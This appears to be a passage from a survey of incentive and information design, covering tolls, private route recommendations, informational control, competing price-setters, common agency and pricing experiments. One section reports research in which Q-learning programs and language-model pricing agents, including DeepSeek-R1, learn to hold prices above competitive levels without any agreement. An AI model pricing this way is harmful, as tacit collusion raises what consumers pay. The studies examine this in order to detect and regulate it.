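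An invented example with one user shows how this can happen. The user puts a share x of its budget into the resource, which fails with probability x² and otherwise returns 3x per unit more than the safe option. If α = 0.5 and k = 1, raising the tax from 0 to 1 per unit increases x from 0.44 to about 0.48. The tax takes most of the return, and the user invests more because higher use raises the return per unit, which makes up for part of the tax. With α = 1, the same tax would make the user stop using the resource.

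Hota and Sundaram also show that charging identical loss-averse agents different tax rates leads to higher total use than charging them all the average rate. Their proofs fix the reference point at the safe option and leave out people's tendency to misjudge probabilities.

Satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough, has received less attention in incentive design. Suppose drivers with a sensitivity of 1 all start on the second road, face a toll of 0.5, and leave only while their trip costs more than 1.1. They stop leaving when 60 percent remain, and the average trip then takes 0.76 hours, very close to the best possible average. If they tolerated a cost of 1.5, nobody would move. Ratliff and colleagues list satisficing among the models that researchers still have to build into incentive design for large, changing systems.

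The karma experiment tested a scheme on real people in large groups, but was not designed to test any of these theories. Its results suggest that a single correction to the standard model may not be enough, because on average the same people bid as if they planned far ahead when urgency was high and as if they cared little about later rounds when it was low.

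## Steering by information instead of payment

Tolls and subsidies change what an option costs. A designer who knows more than the agents can also influence them by choosing what to tell them, which economists call information design. For example, a navigation service may learn of an accident before most drivers do. The designer commits in advance to a rule for what to tell each agent in each situation. The agents know the rule, work out what the message they receive implies, and follow advice only if it is in their interest.

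Hiding a fact is different from lying about it. If the designer hides an accident from everyone, drivers have nothing new to act on, whereas a false report can change what they do, but only while they believe it. If the designer publishes the rule for choosing messages, drivers who interpret their messages correctly are right on average, although the advice can still turn out badly on a particular day. Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2022) note in *Avoiding Unintended Consequences* that much of the research allows deceitful private signals, and they limit their own study to public, truthful ones.

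### Private recommendations on two roads

Suppose the first road still takes 1 hour, while the second takes x hours in a good state and x + 1 hours in a bad one, such as after an accident. The two states are equally likely, and only the authority knows which one has occurred.

If the authority announces the state, everyone takes the second road in the good state and the first road in the bad one, and spends an hour either way. If it says nothing, drivers expect the second road to take x + 0.5 hours, so half take each road and the average trip is still an hour. No other public announcement does better, because drivers who share the same information move onto the second road until they expect it to take an hour.

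The authority can do better by advising drivers privately. It recommends the second road to a randomly chosen 60 percent of drivers in the good state and 20 percent in the bad state, and the first road to the rest.

| Scheme | Share on second road, good state | Share on second road, bad state | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Public announcement of the state | 100% | 0% | 1 |
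| Private recommendations | 60% | 20% | 0.90 |
| Direct command | 50% | 0% | 0.875 |

Three times as many drivers hear "second road" in the good state as in the bad one, so a driver who hears it puts the chance of the good state at 75 percent. The second road takes 0.6 hours in the good state and 1.2 in the bad one, which averages 0.75 for this driver, so the driver follows the advice. A driver who hears "first road" puts the chance of the good state at one third and expects the second road to take exactly an hour, so switching brings no gain. If the authority sent 21 percent of drivers to the second road in the bad state instead of 20, those told "first road" would strictly prefer to obey, at almost no loss.

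Researchers call this requirement the obedience constraint. For every recommended road r and every alternative a,

Σ_s μ(s) · π_r(s) · [c_a(s) − c_r(s)] ≥ 0.

Here μ(s) is the probability of state s, π_r(s) is the share of drivers who receive recommendation r in that state, and c_a(s) and c_r(s) are the two travel times when all drivers follow their recommendations. When the recommendation is to take the first road, the sum is 0.5 · 0.4 · (0.6 − 1) + 0.5 · 0.8 · (1.2 − 1) = 0.

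Sending some drivers onto the second road in the bad state gives the others a reason to follow the advice to take the first. If nobody were on the second road in that state, a driver who ignored this advice would never lose time, because the second road would take an hour in the bad state, the same as the first, and less than an hour in the good state.

The authority would gain nothing from sending drivers messages richer than route recommendations. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) proves a version of the revelation principle for road traffic. The authority can replace any message with a recommendation of the route that the driver would have chosen after hearing it. Drivers will follow these recommendations, and the traffic will stay the same.

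### When advice can match direct command

The best private recommendations in this example send about 65 percent of drivers to the second road in the good state and 15 percent in the bad state. The average travel time is then 0.896 hours, compared with 0.875 hours if drivers could be ordered onto particular roads.

*Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) gives the condition for two roads to have no such gap. Let d be how many hours longer the first road takes than the second when both are empty, and let a₁ and a₂ be the hours added to each road's travel time when it carries all the traffic. If only d is uncertain, and it doesn't vary too widely, advice can match direct command exactly when the average of d² is at least 2a₂ times the average of d and at least −2a₁ times it. In the example, d is 1 or 0 and a₂ is 1, so the average of d² is 0.5, below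 the required 1.

The condition is easier to meet when d varies more. Ambrogio and colleagues give an example with two roads, each of which takes an hour longer when it carries all the traffic than when it is empty. When empty, the first takes 2 hours and the second takes either 1.8 + x or 1.8 − x hours, with equal probability. The average is 2.4 hours for any x, whether the authority announces the state or says nothing. If the authority assigned drivers to roads directly, the average would be 2.395 − x²/8 hours. By the condition above, private advice matches this once x reaches 0.6. At x = 0.8 the average is 2.315 hours, a saving of about five minutes. At x = 0, drivers already know everything the authority knows, so its advice can't change their choices.

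Obedience is one equilibrium, but a designer would like to know that no other equilibrium is worse. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2025), in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, prove that every equilibrium gives the intended outcome in a class of games that includes choosing between parallel roads that slow as traffic grows. The designer divides the drivers into groups and gives everyone in a group the same advice. For the 60 and 20 percent scheme, the designer needs five equal groups and advises three of them, chosen at random, to take the second road in the good state, and one in the bad state.

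Their guarantee does not cover services that people value more when others use them. In one of their examples, staying out of a platform is worth 1. If a share y of people join, joining is worth 4y when y is below one half and 4 − 4y otherwise. Without advice, there are three equilibria, and each gives an average of 1. The designer can raise the average to 4/3 by secretly drawing lots, advising everyone to stay out with probability one third and a random half to join otherwise. The lottery creates the uncertainty that makes the advice worth following, since nothing about the platform is uncertain. But if everyone ignores the advice and stays out, nobody gains by joining alone.

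### When more information makes drivers slower

Learning about roads they didn't know existed can also slow drivers down. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) defines the paradox in its title as a case in which a group of drivers learns of additional roads and ends up with longer journeys itself. The ordinary Braess paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down, is a special case.

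In one of their examples, drivers can take a direct road or go through a midpoint. Two roads, A and B, lead to the midpoint, and two more, C and D, lead on from it. When a road carries x units of traffic, the travel times are:

- x for the direct road
- x/2 for A
- x + 3/4 for B
- 4x/3 for C
- 2 for D

The first group has 3.25 units of drivers who know the direct road, B, and C. The second has 1 unit of drivers who know the direct road, A, and D. At equilibrium, 2.5 units of the first group take the direct road and the remaining 0.75 take B and C. The second group takes A and D, and every trip has a travel time of 2.5.

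Once the first group learns about A, some of its drivers combine A with C. This makes A busier, so the second group moves to the direct road. The direct road then becomes more crowded for the first group too, and every trip ends up taking 2.75.

The paradox can't happen on parallel roads. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a network rules it out for all delay functions only if the network consists of sections joined end to end, where each route through a section includes at least one road that no other route uses. They conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out, because few real networks have this form. This doesn't show that the paradox is common, because on other networks it occurs only with certain delays and certain gaps in what drivers know.

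Better traffic information doesn't necessarily help. In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) simulated individual vehicles and found that the ordinary Braess paradox can persist when drivers rely on their own experience or on information like that in a navigation app.

### Tolls and information together

Public information about current conditions can also lengthen the average trip on parallel roads. Suppose the time on each of two roads, in hours, is the square of the share of drivers using it, and on half of all days an accident adds an hour to the second road. If drivers don't know whether there has been an accident, three quarters take the first road and everyone expects a trip of 0.5625 hours. If the authority tells them, they split evenly on days without an accident and the trip takes 0.25 hours. On days with an accident they all take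 the first road and the trip takes an hour, so the average rises to 0.625 hours.

Tolls that change with the announcement reverse this result. With the best toll for uninformed drivers, the average travel time is 0.479 hours. If the authority announces the state and sets the best toll for each state, the average falls to 0.458 hours. Ferguson and colleagues prove that on parallel roads, public information never raises the average travel time if the authority sets the best tolls for each announcement. The authority could always choose tolls that keep traffic as it was without the announcement, so the best tolls can't do worse. For roads without tolls, Ferguson and colleagues prove only a limit on how much public information can raise or lower the average, and the limit is the same in both directions.

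In the earlier example with the constant road, a toll of 0.5 on the second road and a public announcement of the state give an average of 0.875 hours, the same as direct command. The best toll without an announcement is 0.25, which gives 0.9375 hours. Tolls with public information outperform private recommendations here, and drivers have no reason to doubt the announcement. But each driver's travel time and toll still add up to the equivalent of an hour until the authority returns the revenue, whereas recommendations leave the average driver better off without a refund.

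The proof assumes that the authority can change its tolls as often as its announcements and that all drivers weigh money against time in the same way, both of which are difficult in practice. Ferguson and colleagues leave to future work the cases where tolls can't depend on the announcement and where whoever sets the tolls knows less than whoever informs the drivers.

### Reasons to ignore the advice

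The results on private recommendations come from proofs, worked examples and simulations that assume drivers know the designer's rule and the probability of each state, and reason correctly from them. In the example with 60 and 20 percent, a driver who thinks the good state has a chance of just 51 percent instead of 50 will ignore the advice to take the first road.

Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, look for recommendations that all drivers will follow as long as their beliefs stay within a given distance of the designer's. The larger the distance, the fewer recommendations qualify, so the best achievable travel time can only get worse. In the two-road example, the authority can send about 70 percent of drivers to the second road in the good state and 16 percent in the bad one. Even a driver who gives the good state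 a 60 percent chance will then obey, and the average travel time rises only from 0.896 to 0.908 hours.

The designer can always get drivers to obey by recommending what they would choose if they knew the state, but here that removes the whole benefit. If the designer can use only certain splits of traffic, there may be no workable recommendations. This happened in some of Hu and Ferguson's simulations of random five-road networks as the required distance grew.

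The authority may also be tempted to break its rule. On a bad day it could lower the average from 1.04 hours to 1 by sending nobody to the second road, and on a good day from 0.76 to 0.75 by sending only half the drivers there. If it did this regularly and drivers knew, those told to take the first road would expect the second to take only 0.83 hours and would switch. The authority could make its promise credible by publishing each day's state and recommendations afterwards, provided knowing yesterday's state does little to help predict today's. Novikov describes work by economists on designers who keep their commitments only with some probability. In one such model, a higher probability never leaves the designer worse off.

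Drivers can undo the scheme by sharing their recommendations. If two friends receive different recommendations, they can infer that the good state has a 60 percent chance. The one who was going to take the first road now expects the second to take 0.84 hours and switches. A large group of friends could work out the state almost exactly from the share who received each recommendation.

A rival app that reported the state would have the same effect. Its first users would average 0.8 hours instead of 0.9 while other drivers followed the recommendations. If everyone switched to it, they would all be back to an hour, so competition between platforms threatens this scheme in particular.

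Drivers who use no app are less of a problem. If a fifth of drivers use no app and always take the second road, the authority can keep the average at 0.90 by sending half of the remaining drivers there in the good state and none in the bad state. If half use no app, the authority does best by telling the other half the truth, which gives an average of 0.9375. *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (2020) computes the best messages for different participation rates. In one of its examples, full disclosure is the best public message whatever share of drivers take part.

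The scheme may be harder to sustain when it is used repeatedly. A driver who follows the 60 and 20 percent scheme and later checks both travel times finds that the other road was faster on 30 percent of days. The driver loses 24 minutes on 20 percent of all days and 12 minutes on another 10 percent. Following the advice also doesn't reduce the driver's average travel time, because always taking the second road gives the same average of 0.9 hours as long as everyone else follows the advice. If all drivers always took the second road, the average would be 1.5 hours. Researchers have begun to study how mistrust develops in routing games and whether drivers settle for routes that are good enough. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (2024) considers public announcements to drivers who settle for such routes.

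The scheme also treats people in the same position differently. On a good day, some drive for 36 minutes and others for an hour. Ambrogio and colleagues call a policy fair if everyone making the same trip has the same chance of receiving each message. These differences can then even out over time for regular commuters, but may not for someone who makes the trip once.

In this example, the authority also needs equal chances to get people to obey. If it always sent the same people to the first road, they would learn nothing from its advice, so they would expect the second road to take 0.9 hours and would choose it.

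### Control without shared beliefs

Information design normally assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities and knows the designer's rule. The Russian school of active systems drops both assumptions in what it calls informational control. Novikov and A. G. Chkhartishvili set out the theory systematically in 2003, building on V. A. Lefebvre's work of the 1960s and 1970s on influencing an opponent's reasoning.

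In their basic model, each agent has a definite belief about the unknown quantity, a belief about what each other agent believes, and so on. These beliefs may be false and may contradict each other. Each agent chooses its best action given what it expects the others to do, including imagined versions of them, which the school calls phantom agents. The designer chooses which beliefs to create, within limits on what it can make agents believe.

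Agents accept the designer's messages without asking why it sent them, so the designer does not need to commit to a published rule. The designer may instead require the outcome to be stable, meaning that every agent observes what it expected, and this can happen even when the agents' beliefs are false.

In the original two-road example, the second road always takes x hours. Suppose the authority convinces half the drivers that it takes at least an hour however few people use it, while the other half know the truth. The misled drivers take the first road and spend an hour, while the others take the second and spend half an hour. The average is 0.75 hours, the lowest possible, and nobody's own journey contradicts their beliefs. But if any of the misled drivers try the second road or ask a colleague who uses it, they will discover the lie.

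Informational control can work through true messages. In later versions of the theory, agents consider several situations possible and the designer truthfully rules some out. Novikov gives the example of a bus driver who can't tell whether a child is near the road, and a child who can't tell whether a bus is coming. If the driver sounds the horn, the child learns about the bus, but the driver still doesn't know whether a child is there.

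Economists have come somewhat closer to the Russian approach by studying agents who start with different probabilities or don't update them by the standard rule. Novikov reports that none of these models allows the chains of false beliefs about other people's beliefs that informational control can use. He also found no publications by his own school between 2020 and 2026 on the economists' standard model of persuasion.

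## Several price-setters in one market

Most of the designers so far have faced no competition for their agents. A ride-hailing platform does, because a driver who dislikes its bonus can open a rival's app. To keep that driver, the platform has to offer at least as much as the rival, which can change its offer at any time. Ratliff and colleagues point out that incentive design often relies on agents having no outside option, or one that doesn't compete with the designer's offer.

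Rivals also disturb each other's experiments. Suppose a driver works one more hour for a platform for every dollar by which its bonus exceeds the rival's. The platform tests a 50-cent raise in its bonus, and that same week the rival raises its own by 25 cents. The driver works 0.25 more hours instead of 0.5, so the platform concludes that drivers respond half as strongly as they do. If the rival matched every change, pay would seem to have no effect. More data would not correct the estimate as long as the two bonuses kept moving together.

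### Private owners on the two roads

Several price-setters can do worse than one even when nobody has anything to learn. Suppose a firm owns the second road, which takes x hours when a share x of drivers uses it, while the first road is free and always takes an hour. At a toll of p, measured in hours, x = 1 − p and the owner earns p(1 − p). It earns most at p = 0.5, when half the drivers use its road and the average trip takes 0.75 hours. This toll also minimises social cost.

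This happens because the owner's revenue, x(1 − x), equals the travel time saved compared with everyone spending an hour. Travel time plus toll comes to 1 for every driver on either road, so the owner collects the whole saving and wants it to be as large as possible. The result holds only if the free road never slows down, all drivers weigh money against time in the same way, and a single owner controls the whole second road.

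If each road's travel time in hours instead equals its share of the drivers, the average travel time without tolls is 0.5 hours, which is already the minimum. The owner of one road would still charge a toll of 0.5, which would leave that road with a quarter of the drivers and raise the average to 0.625 hours. The toll pushes drivers onto the free road, and the congestion there makes the owner's remaining customers more willing to pay.

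The result can also fail when drivers differ. Suppose the first road again takes an hour, and 30 percent of drivers have a price sensitivity of 0.5 while the rest have 2. The owner then charges 1.4 and serves only the first group, and the average trip takes 0.79 hours. In *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975) studied queues and found that the toll that raises the most revenue can be above, below or equal to the best toll when customers value waiting time differently.

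Suppose the second road is split into two consecutive segments with separate owners. If one owner charges q, the other earns p(1 − q − p) by charging p and does best at p = (1 − q)/2, so in the equilibrium with traffic both charge 1/3. The full trip then costs 2/3 in tolls, only a third of drivers take the second road, and the average time rises to about 0.778 hours. Together the owners earn 2/9, less than the 1/4 a single owner would earn, because each ignores the customers its toll takes from the other. A merger would therefore lower the total toll and raise profits. With n owners of consecutive segments, the share of drivers using the road falls to 1/(n + 1). There is also an equilibrium with no traffic, because if both owners charge an hour or more, neither can attract anyone by cutting its own toll.

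In *Costs of Competition in General Networks*, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar study how large this kind of loss can be. They measure surplus, the value of trips to travellers minus the delay. If empty roads take no time to travel and the owners settle on fixed prices, the surplus is at least half of the highest possible, however many owners there are. If empty roads take time, as real ones do, the surplus can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible.

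Owners of parallel roads do less damage. *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets* (Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, 2005) gives an example with two roads, where a road carrying a share x of the traffic has a delay of x²/3 on the first and 2x/3 on the second. A firm that owned both would set tolls that put two thirds of traffic on the first road, which minimizes the average delay at 0.173. Separate owners charge 0.61 and 0.44. The first road's share then falls to 58 percent and the average delay rises to 0.183, slightly worse than the 0.179 without tolls. Each owner adds a markup because the drivers it turns away slow the rival's road, which makes that road a poorer alternative for the drivers who stay.

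Travellers may still prefer two owners to one. A single owner raises both tolls until travellers gain nothing from a trip, while competing owners usually charge less. With competing owners on parallel roads, at most a sixth of the surplus is also lost, if empty roads cause no delay and the owners settle on fixed prices. When delay rises very steeply with traffic, the owners may instead vary their prices at random, and the surplus on a particular occasion can then be close to zero.

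### Several principals with one agent

Economists use the term common agency for cases where several principals try to influence the same agent. Suppose an agent who does u units of work bears a cost of u²/2, and each unit is worth 1 in total, so u = 1 gives the greatest total benefit net of cost. A single principal that pays w per unit gets u = w and earns w(1 − w), so it pays 1/2 per unit and gets half a unit of work. If two principals each receive half of the benefit, each pays 1/6 per unit and the agent does only a third of a unit. Each principal pays less because the other shares the benefit of the work it pays for.

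With n principals, the agent does 1/(n + 1) units, the same formula as for traffic on the split road. In *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Zuo (2026) derives a general version for costs that grow as a fixed power of effort.

Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, proved that risk-neutral principals who act separately always get the agent to take the resulting action at the lowest possible total cost. That action is efficient only if the principals, acting together, could have obtained the ideal action at its ideal cost. The principals in the example could not, because they pay per unit and charge no fixed fee, so even a single principal leaves the agent a profit.

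Hidden preferences are harder to handle with several principals. By the revelation principle, a single designer loses nothing by asking agents for their type. Pavan and Calzolari (2010) explain that the principle fails with several principals because what an agent wants from one depends on what the others have offered. Suppose a driver will work up to 40 hours a week and cares only about income. Platform B offers 300 dollars for 20 hours or 700 dollars for 40. To hire the driver for 20 hours, platform A then has to pay at least 400 dollars. If B cuts its 40-hour offer to 600 dollars, A needs to pay only 300. If B keeps the 700-dollar offer but withdraws the 20-hour one, A has to pay 700.

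If platforms A and B each ask drivers what the other offers, each platform's rule will refer to the other's without end. Economists avoid this regress with the menu theorem, under which any equilibrium outcome can also arise when each principal just posts a menu and lets the agent choose. The theorem does not determine which menus the principals will post.

*Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) finds some of them by doing what platform A did above. For each contract A might offer, the method calculates the most the driver could earn by combining that contract with something from B's menu. With those values, A's problem becomes an ordinary menu problem with one designer. The principals' solutions are consistent with one another if the agent can break every tie in a way that suits all the principals at once. The method works best when each principal cares only about its own contract, as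 when a platform doesn't mind how many hours its drivers work elsewhere.

It also misses equilibria that depend on offers nobody accepts. For example, B's 40-hour contract raises what A must pay even if every driver turns it down and splits the week between the platforms.

Most of these models are static, but *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication* (2017) treats the problem in continuous time and characterises the equilibrium by a system of optimal-control equations that the principals must solve jointly.

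### Why rivals may experiment too little

A designer with a rival may lose its agents before it benefits from its experiments. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies two firms that each choose a learning method in advance. Users arrive one at a time and pick a firm, and each firm learns only from its own users. The firms charge nothing and compete on quality, as search engines do.

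If every user picks the firm with the higher expected quality, each firm does best by never experimenting on purpose. Suppose the familiar service is worth 0.6 to a user and an untried one is worth 0.5 on average but could be worth 0.9. A user who knows that a firm is about to try the new service goes to the rival, so the firm learns nothing about the new service.

The result changes if a small fraction of users choose at random. Each firm can then experiment on the random users it gets, and a firm with a sufficiently better learning method eventually wins all the other users. But a firm can beat any given method by mixing that method with rounds in which the firm offers only what looks best at the time, so there is usually no stable pair of methods.

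In simulations where users judged firms by their recent record, the firm that didn't experiment often won. The other firm's early tests lowered its reputation, so it had fewer users to learn from and fell further behind. Firms experimented more when they entered the market first, and users were better off than when both firms entered together. But the head start also made it harder for the second firm to compete, because even a small advantage in data could grow into a large difference in market share.

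Aridor and colleagues leave out payments, and the firms in their model never react to each other. A platform that tests bonuses is in a somewhat different position, because a low bonus sends drivers to the rival while a high one attracts them. Competition might therefore distort which bonuses platforms test rather than stop them from testing.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Competitors can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price and 6 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 for one week, after which both earn 6. Undercutting therefore gains the seller 5 once and loses it 4 in every later week, so it is not profitable for a seller that values each week at least five ninths as much as the week before.

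*Institutional AI* (2026) traces research on whether software could find such an arrangement by itself to work on automated repricing in the late 1990s. By 2016, repricing software was widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so programs often competed with other programs. The best-known simulations, published by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each market situation. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. If the situation includes the rival's last price, the program can learn that low prices follow a price cut.

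*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that identical Q-learning programs in these simulations learned to hold prices above the competitive level. The programs did so even when the firms' costs differed and demand varied at random, but less when the programs gave less weight to the future. Later studies found that the outcome depends on how the programs explore and whether they are alike.

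In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other learning programs in all 28 pairings, including each program against itself. The cheaper seller won all the customers, and each market ran for ten million periods. In 25 pairings, prices ended near the competitive level. The clearest exception was UCB, a program that always charges the price with the most optimistic profit estimate. When two copies of UCB competed, their prices stayed 93 percent of the way from cost to the price ceiling. The copies may have tested the same prices at the same time, so neither learned what it would gain by undercutting the other.

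These results do not refute the earlier ones, because none of the seven programs used Q-learning and a seller gains more from undercutting when it captures the whole market.

Critics also objected that such programs learn too slowly to matter. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the objection that the programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Bichler and colleagues also found slow learning when both programs learned only from their own profits. The typical market took about 600,000 periods to settle, or 68 years at one price change an hour. These programs were settling on competitive prices, however, so slow learning can also delay competition. Programs that used the rival's observed price to calculate what every other price would have earned settled within 10,000 periods.

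Field evidence suggests that the concern extends beyond simulations to real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted it. This pattern is more consistent with software jointly keeping prices high than with software helping an individual firm price well.

### Sellers that use language models

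A language model needs no training in a particular market, because the seller can describe the task in ordinary words. This answers much of the objection about slow learning. Keppo and colleagues tested agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 in simulated markets. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits but was not told how demand worked. The researchers instructed some agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and others over a short one.

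| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |

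The results in the table partly address the criticism that earlier experiments were unrealistic because all the sellers were identical. Most differences between sellers weakened the effect, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The Q-learning result is weak evidence about the long run, since these markets ran for only 1,000 periods and Q-learning programs usually need far more.

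How a firm connects the model to the market also affects prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw the raw record of both sellers' recent prices and set a new price every period kept prices high, even though the cheaper seller won every customer. Other agents received a summary every 25 periods and replied with a range of prices and a probability for each. Two of these agents moved towards competitive prices. When agents of different designs competed, one sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices could stay above cost without ever settling. An authority that inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what keeps prices high.

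The markets in these experiments are still much simpler than real ones. Firms have begun to use such systems. Delta Air Lines, for example, has announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares. But Keppo and colleagues consider the deployments too recent to have produced large-scale field data.

### Rules set above the designers

A regulator can also set rules for the designers, and the simplest is a cap on what they may charge. On the split road, a cap of 0.25 per segment restores the best outcome. Both owners would like to charge more, so both charge the cap, the total toll is 0.5 and the average trip takes 0.75 hours. If a single owner held the whole road, a cap of 0.25 on its toll would raise the average to 0.8125 hours, because three quarters of drivers would use the road. The regulator therefore needs to know how ownership is divided before it chooses a cap.

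Harks, Schröder and Vermeulen (2018), in *Toll Caps in Privatized Road Networks*, study a single toll cap for all the owners of parallel roads. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, the first road takes x hours when a share x of drivers uses it, and the second takes ten times its share. Without tolls, drivers split between the roads in the way that minimizes the average travel time, which is 0.91 hours. Without a cap, private owners charge 7 on the first road and 4 on the second, which pushes too many drivers onto the second road and raises the average to 1.73 hours. Under a cap of 1, both owners charge 1. Equal tolls don't affect the choice of road, so the average returns to 0.91 hours.

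A single cap on tolls can't always bring total travel time close to the minimum. With two roads and straight-line delays, the best cap keeps travel time within 8/7 of the minimum. For more general delays, it keeps travel time within twice the minimum, provided the owners would settle on stable tolls without a cap. If they wouldn't settle, even the best cap can leave travel time arbitrarily far above the minimum. Harks and colleagues cite a proof that separate caps for each road can always achieve the minimum, for instance when each cap equals the marginal-cost toll. But regulators often aren't allowed to treat owners differently, and to set separate caps they would need the same information as an authority that set the tolls itself.

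These results come from models in which owners know how drivers respond. Price caps could have side effects when sellers are still learning. In some of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, one agent kept returning to the highest price the experiment allowed. A legal cap would lower that maximum, but it might also give sellers a price to converge on.

Keppo and colleagues suggest policies that limit data sharing and keep pricing software diverse. They say their result on unequal access to data supports limiting data sharing, and they relate it to the US Department of Justice's case against RealPage over information sharing. But in Bichler and colleagues' simulations, the programs that used rivals' prices also reached competitive prices fastest. Hiding prices could therefore help with some pricing programs but slow others in reaching competitive prices.

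For ride-hailing, Ratliff and colleagues propose combining a cap on fares with a floor under drivers' revenue, but they do not estimate the effects. The common-agency example suggests that the form of the floor matters. The single principal pays 0.5 per unit of work, and the agent does half a unit. If a regulator requires at least 0.75 per unit, the agent does 0.75 units and the principal still earns 0.19, down from 0.25. If the required rate is above 1 per unit, the principal would rather close. If the regulator instead guarantees the agent a total income of 0.2 however little it works, the agent stops working, because its gain from working at the old rate was only 0.125. A floor on earnings per ride or per hour worked avoids that problem, although a platform might respond by admitting fewer drivers.

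## Testing a scheme and putting it into use

A scheme that works on paper may fail because people value money differently than the designer assumed, adjust slowly or find a way around the rules. Ratliff and colleagues observe that firms have moved new market technologies from prototype to production without robust ways of certifying how they perform. A more careful designer would take five steps:

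1. List the assumptions the scheme relies on.
2. Simulate what happens when they fail, one at a time and together.
3. Run a trial that can show the effect of applying the scheme to everybody.
4. Decide before the trial which results will end it.
5. Keep measuring after launch, against an estimate of what would have happened without the scheme.

Simulating several failures together matters because errors that are harmless alone can do harm in combination. In the two-road example, suppose the toll on the second road is 0.5. If drivers are 2.5 times as sensitive to the toll as the authority assumed, they all take the first road and spend an hour, the same as with no toll. If the first road takes 1.7 hours instead of 1, the toll changes nobody's route and the trip still takes an hour. If the authority makes both errors, 55 percent of drivers switch to the first road and the average trip takes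 1.14 hours.

Without a stopping rule, a designer may abandon a good scheme after one bad week or keep a bad one in the hope that it improves. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each weekly check uses new data and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing harm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64 percent. Cutting the weekly chance to 0.25 percent lowers the total to about 5 percent, but the checks will miss more cases of real harm. The rule must also give people time to adjust. Drivers who close a tenth of the remaining gap to their new equilibrium each day will have made about half the change after a week.

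### When the two groups affect each other

In a randomised test, which firms call an A/B test, the designer applies the scheme to a random half of the agents and compares them with the other half. This works for a new pill because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient. It can fail badly when both groups share a road or a market, because applying the scheme to one group can then affect the other, a problem statisticians call interference.

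Charging every driver the toll of 0.5 shortens the average trip from 60 minutes to 45, but a test that charges only a random half of them would make the toll appear to add 30 minutes. In such a test, the exempt half all take the second road, which then takes 30 minutes. For a driver who has to pay, the toll and the 30-minute trip together would be as bad as an hour on the first road, and any more traffic would make the second road worse. The charged half therefore take the first road and spend an hour. The exempt drivers' trips are shorter than they would be without a toll, because the toll keeps the other half of the drivers off the second road.

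Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) prove in *Price Experimentation and Interference* that a test of a price rise can, in the same way, give the wrong sign for the effect on profit. In an invented example, a platform lists many similar rooms and raises the price of half of them. A room at price p sells 80 − 3p + 2r nights a quarter, where r is the price of the rooms in the other half.

| | Price | Nights sold | Revenue per room |
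|---|---|---|---|
| All rooms at the old price | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| All rooms at the new price | 22 | 58 | 1,276 |
| Test, rooms at the new price | 22 | 54 | 1,188 |
| Test, rooms at the old price | 20 | 64 | 1,280 |

The test shows a loss of 92 per room, but raising every price would gain 76. Many guests who turned down a more expensive room booked a cheaper one on the same platform, which they couldn't do if all prices rose.

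Johari and colleagues show that if a price rise would lower profit, the test gets the sign right. A firm can therefore believe a test in which higher prices appear to raise profit, but a test in which they appear to lower it may be wrong. A firm that trusts all its tests will tend to keep prices too low. Johari and colleagues also fitted their model to published estimates for Airbnb, the home-rental platform, and found that this error could occur in every city market in the data if the company randomised by listing.

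A correction is possible when the two groups are the same size, because each group then affects the other equally. In the example, average revenue across all rooms rises from 1,200 before the test to 1,234 during it. Only half the rooms changed price, so doubling the rise of 34 gives 68, close to the true gain of 76. This calculation assumes that nothing else changed demand in the meantime.

A firm that only has to decide whether to launch can tolerate some bias, since an estimate that exaggerates the effect but has the right sign still leads to the right decision. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) therefore studies the launch decision separately from the accuracy of the estimate.

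### Randomising whole markets or periods

The designer can keep the groups separate by randomising whole markets, called a cluster design. If 20 pairs of towns each have their own two roads and the authority introduces the toll in ten of the pairs, it will find that trips average 45 minutes with the toll and an hour without. But it has only 20 observations instead of thousands. If average trip times vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 12 minutes because of local conditions, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 5 minutes. The test would probably detect the 15-minute saving, but it could easily miss a saving of 6 minutes.

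Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, compared two ways of assigning fees in a pricing experiment on Airbnb. They grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search. They assigned fees listing by listing in a quarter of the groups, and gave every listing in a group the same assignment in the rest. One arm raised the guest fee for long-standing hosts and the other lowered it. They estimate that interference accounted for about 33 percent of the apparent loss of bookings in the listing-by-listing test, and they treat this as a lower bound on the bias.

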